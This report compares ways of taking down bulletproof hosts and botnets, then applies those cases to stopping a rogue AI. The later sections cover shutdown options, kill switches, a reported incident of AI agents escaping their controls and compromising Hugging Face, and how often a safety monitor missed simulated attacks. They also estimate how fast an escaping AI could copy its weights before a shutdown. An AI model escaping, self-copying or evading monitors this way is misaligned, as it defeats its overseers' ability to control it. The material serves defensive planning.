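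The new settings lasted only until the owner restarted the router, which made them easy to undo if they caused problems. But a restarted router had the same flaw and could be infected again, so the Justice Department urged owners to replace their devices. In November 2024, the security company SecurityScorecard reported that Volt Typhoon was rebuilding the botnet, again from outdated Cisco and Netgear routers.

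## Cutting off bulletproof hosting companies

In June 2026 an ordinary Dutch hosting company took a botnet of at least 17 million infected devices offline after a police investigation, according to NCSC (2026), the Dutch cybersecurity agency. Bulletproof hosts don't cooperate in this way, so other networks, police and governments have tried to remove the hosts themselves. A host's refusal to cooperate would matter just as much if the program to be stopped were an AI system.

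A larger network can take a bulletproof host offline within an hour by refusing to carry its traffic. Police raids take a year or more to prepare but seize the machines. Sanctions alone have done little. The host's customers can usually rent servers elsewhere, whichever method removes it.

### Own addresses or rented ones

The older kind of bulletproof host runs its own autonomous system. McColo, a host in San Jose, California, announced four overlapping prefixes covering about 3,000 addresses. *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* (Stern, 2009) links all four to illicit activity. A host like this can ignore complaints, but it needs at least one upstream network, a larger network that carries its traffic to the rest of the Internet. McColo relied on two upstream networks, and it was easy to identify because so much abuse came from so few addresses.

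Newer hosts sublet servers from legitimate companies. Those companies receive the complaints, and the abuse is harder to trace to the host.

Both kinds of host may hide behind companies in several countries. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* says that McColo used American postal addresses but was controlled by people in Moscow. Stark Industries, which appeared two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, was a British company run by two Moldovan brothers. Intel 471 links the brothers' other company, PQ Hosting, to a Moldovan service that has changed its name many times since 2008. DanaBot's author said in 2018 that he kept his command servers with IronHost, one of the service's earlier names.

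### Inside MaxiDed

The most detailed evidence about this business comes from MaxiDed, a host registered in Dominica. Dutch and Thai police seized its servers in May 2018 and arrested its alleged owner and administrator. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders et al., 2019) analyses more than seven years of its order and payment records. These records match what police intercepted while tapping the main server for over two years, so the operators are unlikely to have falsified them.

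MaxiDed ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers that belonged to legitimate hosting companies. It had no autonomous system or IP addresses of its own. MaxiDed sold the servers under its own name and kept 20% of the price. Each offer listed the kinds of abuse it allowed, such as pirated films, Internet-wide scanning or forged sender addresses. Customers could also get servers for controlling botnets, but the staff kept those off the public list and discussed them in private chats.

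About 15,000 of the 56,000 offers openly allowed some abuse, and customers bought only a fifth of those. With so much unsold supply, prices stayed low. The median dedicated server cost $146 a month if it allowed abuse and $95 if it didn't, while the median virtual server cost $35 and $25 respectively. Servers that allowed riskier kinds of abuse cost much more. Across both types of server, the median price was $50 a month with no abuse allowed, $164 where customers could scan the Internet and $174 where they could forge sender addresses.

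Nearly 6,800 customers paid for servers, and two-thirds of them bought at least one that allowed abuse. Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the legitimate company shut the server down. Those with riskier plans therefore rented for shorter periods, typically one month for forging sender addresses and three months for file sharing. But the legitimate companies ended no more than 23% of leases early in any risk category. In the riskiest category, customers whose leases were ended early lost a median of six days.

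So MaxiDed offered little of the protection that "bulletproof" suggests. It mostly sold servers cheap enough for customers to abandon. One customer who complained about a suspension was told to pay a $300 "abuse fee" to get the server back.

Over seven years, MaxiDed took in $3.4 million in revenue but made only about $280,000 in profit, before wages and office costs, and it was losing money by 2017. Its operators made about $4.4 million from a file-sharing site that ran on servers rented through MaxiDed and distributed child sexual abuse material, among other things.

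Noroozian and colleagues looked for a chokepoint, a part of the business that others could block and MaxiDed could not easily replace:

- **Legitimate hosting companies.** MaxiDed's merchants used 394 of them. Fifteen supplied half the abuse-tolerant servers sold, but the merchants had hundreds of alternatives.
- **Merchants.** Two of them accounted for 70% of the sales of such servers. But outsiders could hardly have identified them. In a sample of 220 server addresses, the public ownership records named a tenant for only 24%, and never MaxiDed.
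- **Payments.** WebMoney, an online payment service, handled the largest share of the revenue, so blocking it might have worked in the early years. By 2018 Bitcoin had almost caught up, and MaxiDed had added eight more cryptocurrencies.

The remaining options were to seize the marketplace, as police did, or to raise its costs. Noroozian and colleagues think MaxiDed's thin profits made it vulnerable to even a small rise in costs. But the file-sharing site weakens that argument, because it gave the owners a reason to keep MaxiDed running at a loss as a source of cheap servers.

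### McColo loses its connections

Upstream networks had more power over McColo because it depended on just two of them, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the Washington Post, spent four months collecting evidence from security companies and showed it to both. On 11 November 2008 they stopped carrying McColo's traffic. *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo* (Claburn, 2008) reports that, according to Hurricane Electric's marketing director, the company cut all its connections to McColo within an hour of looking into the matter. Spamhaus, which tracks spammers, says it and others had been warning about McColo for several years.

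McColo housed the command servers of six major botnets, and spam fell as soon as the infected machines lost contact with them. The monitoring service SpamCop counted 11.9 spam messages a second the next day, 60% below the previous month's average of 30.1. Spamhaus also saw a fall of about 60%, but other reports ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thinks the low figures came from providers that counted only the spam left after blocklists had removed most of the botnets' messages.

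Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, confirmed the drop in spam at a British provider with about 150,000 customers but found it uneven. The provider had rejected 900,000 messages to nonexistent addresses on some days before the shutdown, and rejected about 50,000 a day afterwards. Blocklists also caught a smaller share of the remaining spam, so customers who relied on them would have noticed less improvement.

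Four days after the cut, McColo got back online through a reseller that connected it to the Swedish network TeliaSonera. Spamhaus assumes the reseller hadn't heard the news. TeliaSonera disconnected McColo after complaints (Kirk, 2008, *Dodgy ISP McColo briefly comes online, updates botnet*). Spamhaus says the connection lasted a few hours, while Slashdot's *McColo Briefly Returns, Hands Off Botnet Control* says it lasted about 12.

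In that time, McColo sent up to 15 megabytes of data a second to servers in Russia, and machines infected with Rustock, another spam botnet, received the address of a new command server there. Rustock continued sending spam until a separate takedown in March 2011, which KrebsOnSecurity (2011) describes as possibly the largest botnet takedown up to then. Rustock's operators might have found another way to reach their machines, but the half day online may have kept the botnet running for more than two extra years.

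### What happened to Srizbi

Srizbi, the largest botnet at McColo, had more trouble recovering. The spam service that controlled it rented at least 25 servers there, all in the same building and on the same block of addresses, which Stern calls a critical error.

Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the World’s Worst Spamming Botnet*, estimated Srizbi's size from e-mail traffic at an American university and a company in Tokyo. Srizbi's packets had unusual settings, so the researchers could tell which machines were infected. If *A* infected machines contact one site in a day, *B* contact the other and *C* contact both, the total number is roughly:

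*A* × *B* ÷ *C*

The smaller the overlap, the larger the botnet must be. The formula gave 210,000 to 275,000 active machines a day for April 2008. It assumes that contacting one site doesn't make a machine more likely to contact the other. If some machines sent far more spam than the rest, they would tend to appear at both sites, and the true total would be higher.

In late November 2008, after the security company FireEye ran out of money to register the Srizbi botnet's backup domain names, the botnet's operators registered some and pointed them at servers in Estonia. The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008) reports that about 100,000 infected machines could reach these servers for 13 hours, although many of the machines were probably switched off. Before the servers were disconnected, the operators sent only some spam for Russian speakers, probably as a test.

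Accounts of the next few months conflict. Stern, who worked for the e-mail security company IronPort, writes that Srizbi was again sending 60% of the world's spam by early February 2009. Mori and colleagues found that Srizbi's share of the spam reaching the Tokyo company was 30–45% before the host was cut off but only 8% in February. Different sites receive different spam, and the American university had never got more than 15% of its spam from Srizbi, so neither figure shows how far the botnet recovered worldwide.

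Both sources agree that Srizbi had almost disappeared by March. In February, Microsoft had started targeting Srizbi with the malware removal tool it distributes with Windows updates. Stern credits the tool with cleaning nearly all the infected machines within weeks. He infers this from the fall in Srizbi's spam rather than from a count of cleaned machines. The operators don't seem to have tried to rebuild the botnet. Removing the software from infected machines apparently nearly eliminated Srizbi after cutting off its servers had failed to do so.

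Four weeks after the cut, total spam was at 63% of its earlier level, according to IronPort figures in Computerworld's *Spam levels climb as criminals replace crippled botnets*. *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) cites Google figures that show a full recovery in the second half of March, after four months. In early May, the Tokyo company was still receiving less spam than before the cut.

Spamhaus reports that many of McColo's customers had moved their command servers there from Intercage, another American host, which lost its connections only weeks before McColo did.

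Other hosts found new upstream networks faster. In March 2010, two networks stopped carrying traffic for Troyak, a provider that connected servers controlling the Zeus banking malware. About 100 of the 249 Zeus servers that one project monitored went offline. The Register (2010) reports that 30 soon reconnected, many of them because a Moscow network had begun carrying Troyak's traffic. Researchers quoted by CBS News saw traffic to the servers rise sharply the weekend before the cut. They suspected that the operators knew the cut was coming and were already directing infected machines elsewhere.

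### Raids on data centres

The upstream networks of CyberBunker, a German hosting company, never cut it off. The company operated from 2013 in a former NATO bunker and promised to keep servers online "no matter what". In *CyberBunker 2.0*, Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld (2021) checked routing records from June 2013 to September 2019 and found the same upstream networks throughout. Some methods for detecting bulletproof hosts look for frequent changes of upstream network, so they would have missed CyberBunker.

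Instead, more than 600 police officers raided the bunker in September 2019, after a five-year investigation. They seized about 200 servers from the building, which went five floors underground. They also arrested seven people, none of them in the bunker, according to DatacenterDynamics. DW's *German court jails operators of darknet cyber hub* (2021) reports that a court convicted eight people and sentenced the main defendant to five and a half years.

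The bunker mattered far more to criminals than its domain count and traffic suggest. Kopp and colleagues found only 1,159 ordinary domain names there. At a major Internet provider and a large exchange, they could see 18.9 terabytes of its traffic over six weeks, an amount one fast home connection could have carried. Yet the servers also hosted darknet drug markets, and prosecutors linked them to some 249,000 criminal transactions.

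Police had already shut down one bunker host involving at least two of the accused, KrebsOnSecurity (2019) notes, but that raid had not put them out of business.

Dutch police have carried out several similar seizures since then, in ordinary commercial data centres:

| Date | Host | Servers seized | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Zservers | 127 | None reported |
| November 2025 | CrazyRDP | About 250 | None at the time |
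| May 2026 | WorkTitans and MIRhosting | More than 800 | 2 |
| October 2026 | Unnamed host in Limburg | Dozens | None reported |

Police raided Zservers after an investigation of more than a year, according to a police statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Dutch Police shut down bulletproof hosting provider Zservers and seized 127 servers*. Paganini (2025) reports in *Dutch police takes down bulletproof hosting hub linked to 80+ cybercrime cases* that CrazyRDP had operated since 2022 and had appeared in more than 80 investigations before police acted. When its 250 machines went offline, so did the thousands of virtual servers running on them.

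A seizure also gives police the host's records. *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that officers obtained information on more than 3,000 customers and have begun looking for them. Cutting off a host's traffic upstream yields no such records and leaves the operators with their machines.

Seizing a host's domain name is a weaker measure. On 27 October 2026, the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) announced the seizure of virtualine.net, the website of Virtualine, a host that boasted on a criminal forum about how many complaints it ignored. Martin's *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (2026) reports that Virtualine also traded under at least five other names. Losing the site makes it harder for the host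 to find customers, but doesn't by itself switch off the servers its existing customers rent.

### Sanctions and new company names

Sanctions make it illegal to do business with a host, so they can in principle deprive it of upstream networks, data centres and payment services at the same time. They work only if those suppliers know they are dealing with the sanctioned host.

The European Union sanctioned Stark Industries' owners on 20 May 2025, but they had already reorganised the company. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* found that Stark had started moving its Russian infrastructure to a Moscow company, UFO Hosting, by 10 April. On 8 May, Moldovan and EU media reported from leaked documents that the sanctions were coming. Stark's autonomous system had also passed to a newly registered organisation before the sanctions took effect, according to GreyNoise. The business then continued as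 THE.Hosting, under the Dutch company WorkTitans.

The sanctions had also missed the Dutch provider MIRhosting, one of Stark's two main connections to the Internet. In September, KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) concluded that the sanctions had done little to stop Stark from renaming itself and moving its assets. MIRhosting's founder, Andrey Nesterenko, denies that the transfer was meant to evade the sanctions. He says WorkTitans had acquired the hardware and customers before the sanctions appeared.

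The sanctions gave Dutch investigators a basis for arrests nearly a year later. On 18 May 2026, the financial crime agency arrested Nesterenko and an associate on suspicion of making resources available to sanctioned parties, and seized the 800 servers. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that WorkTitans and MIRhosting had been the networks most used in pro-Russian attacks on Danish government bodies in one week of November 2025. MIRhosting says it found no sign of such attacks in its traffic. The sanctions therefore helped disrupt the network, but only after it had run under a new name for most of a year.

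The United States sanctioned Aeza, a Russian host, in July 2025. In November it sanctioned another Russian host, Media Land, and Hypercore, a British company that it accused Aeza of using to move its IP addresses. A host can rename itself in days, but the United States took more than four months after sanctioning Aeza to add Hypercore to the list.

The operators of Zservers had less time to react. The United States, Britain and Australia announced sanctions on 11 February 2025, and Dutch police raided the data centre the next day. Moving 127 machines overnight is harder than transferring an autonomous system on paper.

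### The methods compared

| Method and case | Speed | Completeness | Collateral damage | Resurgence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream refusal: McColo | Four months of evidence, about an hour to cut | Whole host offline; spam down about 60% | Not measured | Online again for up to 12 hours after four days; spam recovered in about four months |
| Raid: CyberBunker | Five-year investigation | Site closed; about 200 servers seized | Not measured | No measurement; at least two suspects had run an earlier bunker host |
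| Sanctions: Stark | Leaked 12 days before they took effect | Little lasting disruption | Probably small | Reorganised before they took effect |
| Sanctions, then seizure: WorkTitans | Almost a year between the two | More than 800 servers seized | Customers lost their data | Not yet known |

The comparison is rough, because nobody has measured all the cases the same way. Counts of seized servers don't measure how many criminal services stopped, and only McColo's removal, the oldest case, has a good series of measurements from before and after. Upstream providers would do much less damage by refusing to connect a host like MaxiDed, which spread its customers over hundreds of legitimate companies.

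### Innocent customers and cautious networks

Removing a host can hurt people who had nothing to do with its crimes. After the seizure in May 2026, THE.Hosting told its customers that their data could not be recovered. Nesterenko argues that closing a legitimate company harms many innocent people without stopping cybercrime. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but MaxiDed's records suggest that even a host that advertises to criminals may have honest customers. A third of its paying customers never bought a server that allowed abuse, though some may have misused ordinary ones.

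The harm to others varies from host to host. Dutch police say criminals were CrazyRDP's only customers. If so, the seizure hurt almost nobody else. Blocking a prefix that criminals share with legitimate businesses is riskier. The addresses can also stay blocked long after the criminals leave. A year after McColo went offline, its former addresses were still largely unused, partly because many networks had blocklisted them.

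Upstream networks hesitate for several reasons. Monitoring all of a large network's thousands of customers would be prohibitively expensive even if it were legal, according to an article quoted by Linux Today. Evidence of intent is also hard to get, because an honest but careless host can look much like a bulletproof one from outside. Censys' *Hiding in Plain Sight* explains that researchers usually classify a host as bulletproof from its behaviour over a long period, not from definitive proof that it means to help criminals.

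An upstream network that wrongly cuts off a hosting company disconnects innocent people and may have to defend a claim for breach of contract. A court order shifts much of the responsibility for that decision to the court, but it takes time, and public embarrassment has sometimes worked faster. Datamation's *McColo and the Difficulty of Fighting Spam* credits Krebs's articles with forcing a decision after McColo had stalled its upstream networks.

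Official requests can also be contentious. In October 2026, Dutch police seized a server belonging to Autistici/Inventati, an Italian Internet provider, at the request of US authorities. CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider’s Server at US Request* argues that the case raises questions about how exposed European infrastructure is to American legal measures.

Police sometimes have reason to leave a host online while they gather evidence. Spamhaus assumed that McColo's sudden disconnection had disrupted any criminal investigations into its customers. In the MaxiDed case, police tapped the main server for more than two years before they seized it. They ended up with the host's records and two suspects, but its customers could keep using their servers until the seizure.

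## How far the cases carry over to AI systems

No government or company is known to have faced an AI system that had spread across the Internet and resisted being stopped. The nearest real events are smaller. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September 2026, describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and worked together to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Views about anything larger rest on technical analysis, crisis exercises and comparisons with cases such as Egypt's Internet shutdown and the Emotet takedown.

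How hard an AI would be to stop depends largely on where it is running. An AI in a few known data centres would probably be easier to stop than most botnets. An AI with copies on unidentified machines could be harder, because it would have no criminal operator to arrest and could start again from a single surviving copy.

### Shutting down the whole Internet

In a RAND paper of November 2025, Vermeer asks what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened people on a large scale. The paper covers a global Internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses and AI tools built to fight the rogue AI. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so the paper's pessimistic findings don't apply to those.

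Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the Internet. One is to use Egypt's method on a global scale. The largest networks, known as Tier 1 providers, exchange traffic with one another for free and can reach the entire Internet that way. If all of them withdrew their routes at once, nearly everything would become unreachable. They could prolong the outage by ignoring withdrawals from neighbouring networks, as happened by accident during a major failure in 2020.

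For this to stop a rogue AI, three things would have to be true:

- The American government could take control of nearly all the Tier 1 providers at the same time.
- The providers could then stop routing traffic quickly.
- The AI could not set up fast routes of its own through smaller networks.

Vermeer doubts the last of these most, since a highly capable AI might find such routes easily. Control of the providers seems equally doubtful. Most of them are probably based outside the United States, and nobody publishes a definitive list. Egypt's government could threaten its providers' licences and use Telecom Egypt's lines against them, but no government has such power over every large network worldwide. Monitoring systems would also detect the withdrawals and might reverse them automatically.

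A government could try to bypass the providers by attacking BGPSec, an extension of BGP that lets networks check routing messages cryptographically. BGPSec relies on certificates that depend on five regional address registries, including APNIC and RIPE NCC. Anyone who could revoke a provider's certificate could make other networks that use BGPSec reject the provider's routes, but few networks use it. In a 2022 survey of participants in a routing security programme, which was not a representative sample, only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version.

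Vermeer thinks an attack on the domain name system might be more feasible. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the root servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. All twelve would have to stop their servers together, and the attack would take effect only as local copies of the records expired. It would also work only against an AI that needs domain names. A capable AI could presumably manage without them, as some ordinary malware already does. One version of PlugX contacted a fixed IP address, and machines infected with Sality pass information directly to one another.

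The remaining option is to disconnect the exchange points where networks meet, along with the submarine cables. A few exchanges, including those in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and London, carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. By one estimate, 50–70% of all Internet traffic in 2016 passed through the data centres of Loudoun County, Virginia. Vermeer expects disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Disabling all of them would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and large companies would still have private links that bypass the exchanges.

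Disrupting most traffic may not be enough, though. Bitcoin activity in Iran seems to have mostly recovered during the three-month shutdown, while total traffic was still tiny. Copies of an AI might likewise coordinate with short messages over whatever links were left.

Even if one of these methods worked, it would contain the AI without removing it. Egypt's shutdown is some evidence that containment can work, because it seems to have cut some infected machines off from their instructions. But the Conficker worm needed no instructions and kept scanning. A complete copy of an AI would be more like Conficker, since it could keep working without contact with other copies.

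People would then have to find and remove the copies without using the Internet to organise the work. The harm would also grow every day, and Vermeer points out that industrial control systems, finance, public safety and military functions depend on the Internet.

### Electromagnetic pulses and AI tools

A nuclear warhead detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings weaken the pulse, and metal siding without windows can reduce its field strength tenfold. Large data centres might therefore survive an attack that destroyed the power grid people would need for their response. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike.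 Vermeer concludes that such an attack is probably not viable.

AI tools seem more promising to Vermeer, though they are still highly speculative. One idea is "digital vermin", programs that would spread to the same machines as the rogue AI and use up their computing power. Another is a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete the rogue AI's copies.

Police have removed malware remotely, but under much easier conditions than a rogue AI would present. They removed Emotet and PlugX through update channels and commands that the criminals had built. A rogue AI might have no such command, in which case a program sent to hunt it would have to break into each machine, often in a country whose courts had not authorised it. Vermeer also worries that a hunter independent enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself escape human control. The hunter's main advantage would be computing power, since its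 owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would be limited to what it could steal.

### What officials wanted in a simulated crisis

RAND also tested how people might respond to such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise that began in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council for two hours. They included analysts and current and former officials. Vermeer is a co-author, so this work isn't independent of the paper on global shutdowns.

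The exercise opened with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through systems worldwide.

Participants in all four runs questioned whether the United States could shut down vulnerable systems on a wide scale. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or which infrastructure to unplug first. They wanted a plan for targeted shutdowns, made in advance with the companies that build and operate the equipment. Some suggested physical switches, because compromised software might not carry out a shutdown command. Participants in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials needed for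 their response.

Uncertainty about the attacker caused participants as much trouble as the technical problems did. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China was responsible, but wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks if the cause was a rogue AI. They couldn't easily do both, so they looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

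Police preparing a botnet takedown can usually wait until they know who they are dealing with, but participants in this exercise had to choose a response before they had that information.

Many participants in the exercise thought that an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. Their view is weak evidence of how likely such an AI is to spread, because the scenario assumed it was spreading worldwide from the start. The exercise is better evidence about preparation, since people with relevant experience did not know of an existing plan they could use and expected to depend on private companies for information and expertise.

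### Switches at the source

AI companies are trying to stop dangerous behaviour before it leaves their own systems. Axios reports that they can turn off individual servers, but that no single switch shuts down a powerful AI system because it runs on many computers at once.

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has used an automated monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is encouraging, but OpenAI made it when it already understood the incident.

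Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes 40 simulated attacks designed to test the company's monitoring system, each with ten chances of detection. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight all ten times. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

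Other switches act on the resources an AI needs. A product from Salesforce's MuleSoft can block the credentials of one AI agent or of every agent in a company's account. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Authorities could then stop an AI by withholding the licence for its chips, wherever they were. The think tank says that existing versions of the technology would first need better protection against tampering, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to agree to require the technology.

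*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rates how ready the technical measures for such a halt are. It finds no technological obstacle to tracking shipments of AI chips, inspecting data centres or restricting what they do. It gives its lowest rating, which means that not even working prototypes exist, to location tracking built into the chips and to monitoring personal computers. So the measures that are ready now mostly apply to large facilities, where shutting down an AI is already easiest.

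For an emergency, the paper recommends tracing a rogue AI to its hardware, for example through its IP addresses. It also suggests strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms, which would make it harder for an AI to earn money and rent servers. The paper leaves open whether anyone could shut down an AI that had already spread to personal computers.

### Large models need scarce machines

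A botnet can use cheap webcams, but a large AI model needs servers with specialised chips and a great deal of memory to run at a useful speed. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, for example, has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least two such servers or a newer kind. The three million recorders, webcams and routers in the botnets of March 2026 would be almost useless for running such a model. Splitting it across many home computers doesn't solve the problem either, because they would have to exchange data for every word the model produced, over connections thousands of times slower than those inside a data centre.

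Suitable servers are expensive and in heavy demand. Justin Copie, who heads an American company that works with Amazon's cloud division, said people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). An AI that took over such servers would be competing with paying customers, who would probably complain. If it rented them, it would need money and an account, which the host could close.

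The servers are also in buildings with known owners, who generally obey courts. When Microsoft was fighting TrickBot, one hosting company disabled a server within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft. MaxiDed could spread its customers over 394 hosting companies because cheap servers are available almost everywhere. Far fewer companies have large numbers of AI chips, and they have strong reasons of their own to cooperate against a rogue AI.

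The more a rogue AI did, the more evidence it would leave. To cause large-scale harm, it would probably need many copies, and each would use hardware and electricity and send traffic that somebody might notice. Defenders would also have their own AI systems, with legitimate access to far more machines. On this view, a few copies might survive for a long time, but defenders could limit their number, which would remove much of the danger.

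This argument is strong for today's largest models, but it depends on a dangerous model needing that much hardware. In its paper, MIRI hopes that controls could leave personal computers alone, except if advanced models have already spread or better algorithms have greatly reduced the computing power required. Some hardware owners might also refuse to help, as bulletproof hosts do for money, and a government that ran the servers itself could ignore foreign courts.

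### Copies need no operator

An AI model's weights, the numbers set during training, are stored as a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and every copy works as well as the original. If a developer has published the weights, lawful copies exist all over the world, and shutting down that developer's servers does not disable them.

Much of what slowed criminals down would not affect an AI that ran itself. Booter operators quit because they feared arrest. Lumma's customers left after strangers exposed the people behind it, and TrickBot's developers moved on when their program became too easy to recognise. An AI can't be imprisoned and might have no customers to lose. It might still depend on human helpers, who can be frightened or bribed.

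METR judged in 2024 that authorities would find it impractical to locate and shut down hidden clusters of machines running rogue AI.

A rogue AI might also adapt faster than people do. Conficker's author took a few weeks to go from 250 domain names a day to 50,000. Booters whose domains police seized in May 2023 returned after a median of 42 hours. These delays arose partly because people had to notice the problem, write code and sleep. An AI that could program well might respond in minutes and try several solutions at once. Kimwolf's operators moved their command addresses to a blockchain only after defenders repeatedly blocked their servers, but an AI might prepare such a backup in advance.

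Even a fast AI would be delayed by having to find machines with enough memory and get access to them, and it couldn't create more chips by writing better software. It could also make mistakes in planning its survival, as Srizbi's operators did when they kept all their known command servers in one building. The argument about adaptation is therefore most worrying for an AI that already has several places to run.

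### How long a copy takes

The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The table shows how much data such links could carry in the time some of the operations took.

| Operation | Duration | Terabytes at 1 gigabit per second | Terabytes at 10 gigabits per second |
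|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt's main route withdrawal, 2011 | 20 minutes | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI's limit for ruling out a false alarm | 30 minutes | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| Disconnecting McColo, 2008 | About 1 hour | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Collapse of Iran's IPv4 traffic, January 2026 | 2 hours 15 minutes | 1.0 | 10 |

Egypt's withdrawal was fast enough to interrupt a copy started at the same moment over the slower link, but not over the faster one. Iran's shutdown looks slow enough for a copy to finish over either link. The figures for Iran are too high, though, because they are based on the link keeping its full speed to the end, and the country's total traffic was down by nearly 90% after half an hour. But Iran had begun withdrawing its IPv6 routes almost five hours before the main collapse. An AI that recognised this as a warning could have sent two copies abroad over the slower link before IPv4 traffic began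 to fall.

Preparation time is a much bigger problem than execution time. Police prepared their operation against Emotet for almost two and a half years, and in that time the slower link could carry more than 9,000 such copies. An investigation that long makes sense against a botnet that changes little from month to month, but it would be of little use against a program that was still spreading, unless investigators had done most of the preparation before it escaped.

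A slow connection hinders copying large files much more than sending commands. When McColo came back online for up to 12 hours, it sent out data at no more than 15 megabytes a second. That was enough to give the machines infected with Rustock the address of a new server, but 12 hours at that speed would carry only about 650 gigabytes. A developer could use the same difference by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold a model's weights. At 100 megabits per second, a terabyte takes 22 hours to transfer, which gives staff a much better chance of noticing and stopping it.

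Copying the file is also only half of the job. The copy does nothing until it reaches a machine that can run it.

### Comparing AI systems with botnets

On some points an AI would be easier to stop than a botnet, and on others harder.

| | Botnets in these cases | AI in known data centres | AI on unidentified machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware needed | Almost any connected device | Specialised servers | The same, unless a smaller model will do |
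| Consent of owners | Victims usually don't know | Owners can switch the servers off | Somebody must first find and persuade the owners |
| Dependence on a controller | Usually a command server or contact with other machines | None for a complete copy | None for a complete copy |
| Preparation time | Often years | Possibly hours, with plans and authority in place | Unknown |
| Needed for a comeback | The code and someone willing to use it | One copy of the weights and somewhere to run it | One copy of the weights and somewhere to run it |

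The best reason for optimism about disabling a large AI model is that it needs expensive hardware. Conficker infected millions of machines whose owners barely noticed, and nearly a million were still infected after six years. A large model could run on far fewer machines, and the owner of an expensive server is more likely to investigate a slowdown than the owner of an old Windows computer.

Police disabled the Emotet botnet by taking over the servers that controlled its infected machines. An AI system might be harder to disable this way, because its copies could each make their own decisions without a central server. Losing contact would still make it harder for the copies to share information or act together, and copies that had diverged might even work against each other. But defenders could not assume that a copy was harmless just because it had stopped communicating.

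Preparation time would depend mostly on work done before the emergency. Microsoft could get TrickBot's new servers disabled within hours only because it had prepared in advance. The equivalent for AI would be a list of large data centres, people at each one who could switch off the right servers, and legal authority that didn't have to wait for a new investigation. Vermeer also concludes that coordination before a crisis could make rapid local and national responses possible, and considers these more promising than one country acting alone on a global scale.

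The cases are most discouraging on the conditions that allow a comeback. Emotet returned after almost ten months because its operators had kept the code and another gang had kept access to infected machines. For an AI, the weights would be equivalent to the code, and nobody would have to choose to revive it if a copy was still running. Stopping 99% of the copies would be a great success by the standards of botnet takedowns, but it might only delay a comeback.

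### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Persian Gulf. The attacks show what happens to software when the machines it runs on are lost. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, remarks that the cloud runs on data centres at physical addresses, which a drone can hit.

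Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, groups its data centres into regions. Each region has several availability zones, separate sites meant to take over from one another after a fire or power cut. The United Arab Emirates region had three zones. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that objects hit the first zone at about 16:30 local time on 1 March and started a fire, and that around 60 AWS services went down in the area.

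The strikes soon disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain. Water from the fire-fighting systems added to the damage. Three large banks reported serious outages, and Careem, a ride-hailing and food delivery service, stopped working. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual backup plans failed because they did not allow for losing several sites at once.

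Operators got much of the software running again within days by moving it to AWS sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon* reports that Careem, several financial apps and the delivery service Talabat had recovered while the local data centres were still mostly out of action. EnterpriseAM moved its own website and restored the missing data by hand from its office systems. The bank ADCB still had no working app or contact centre.

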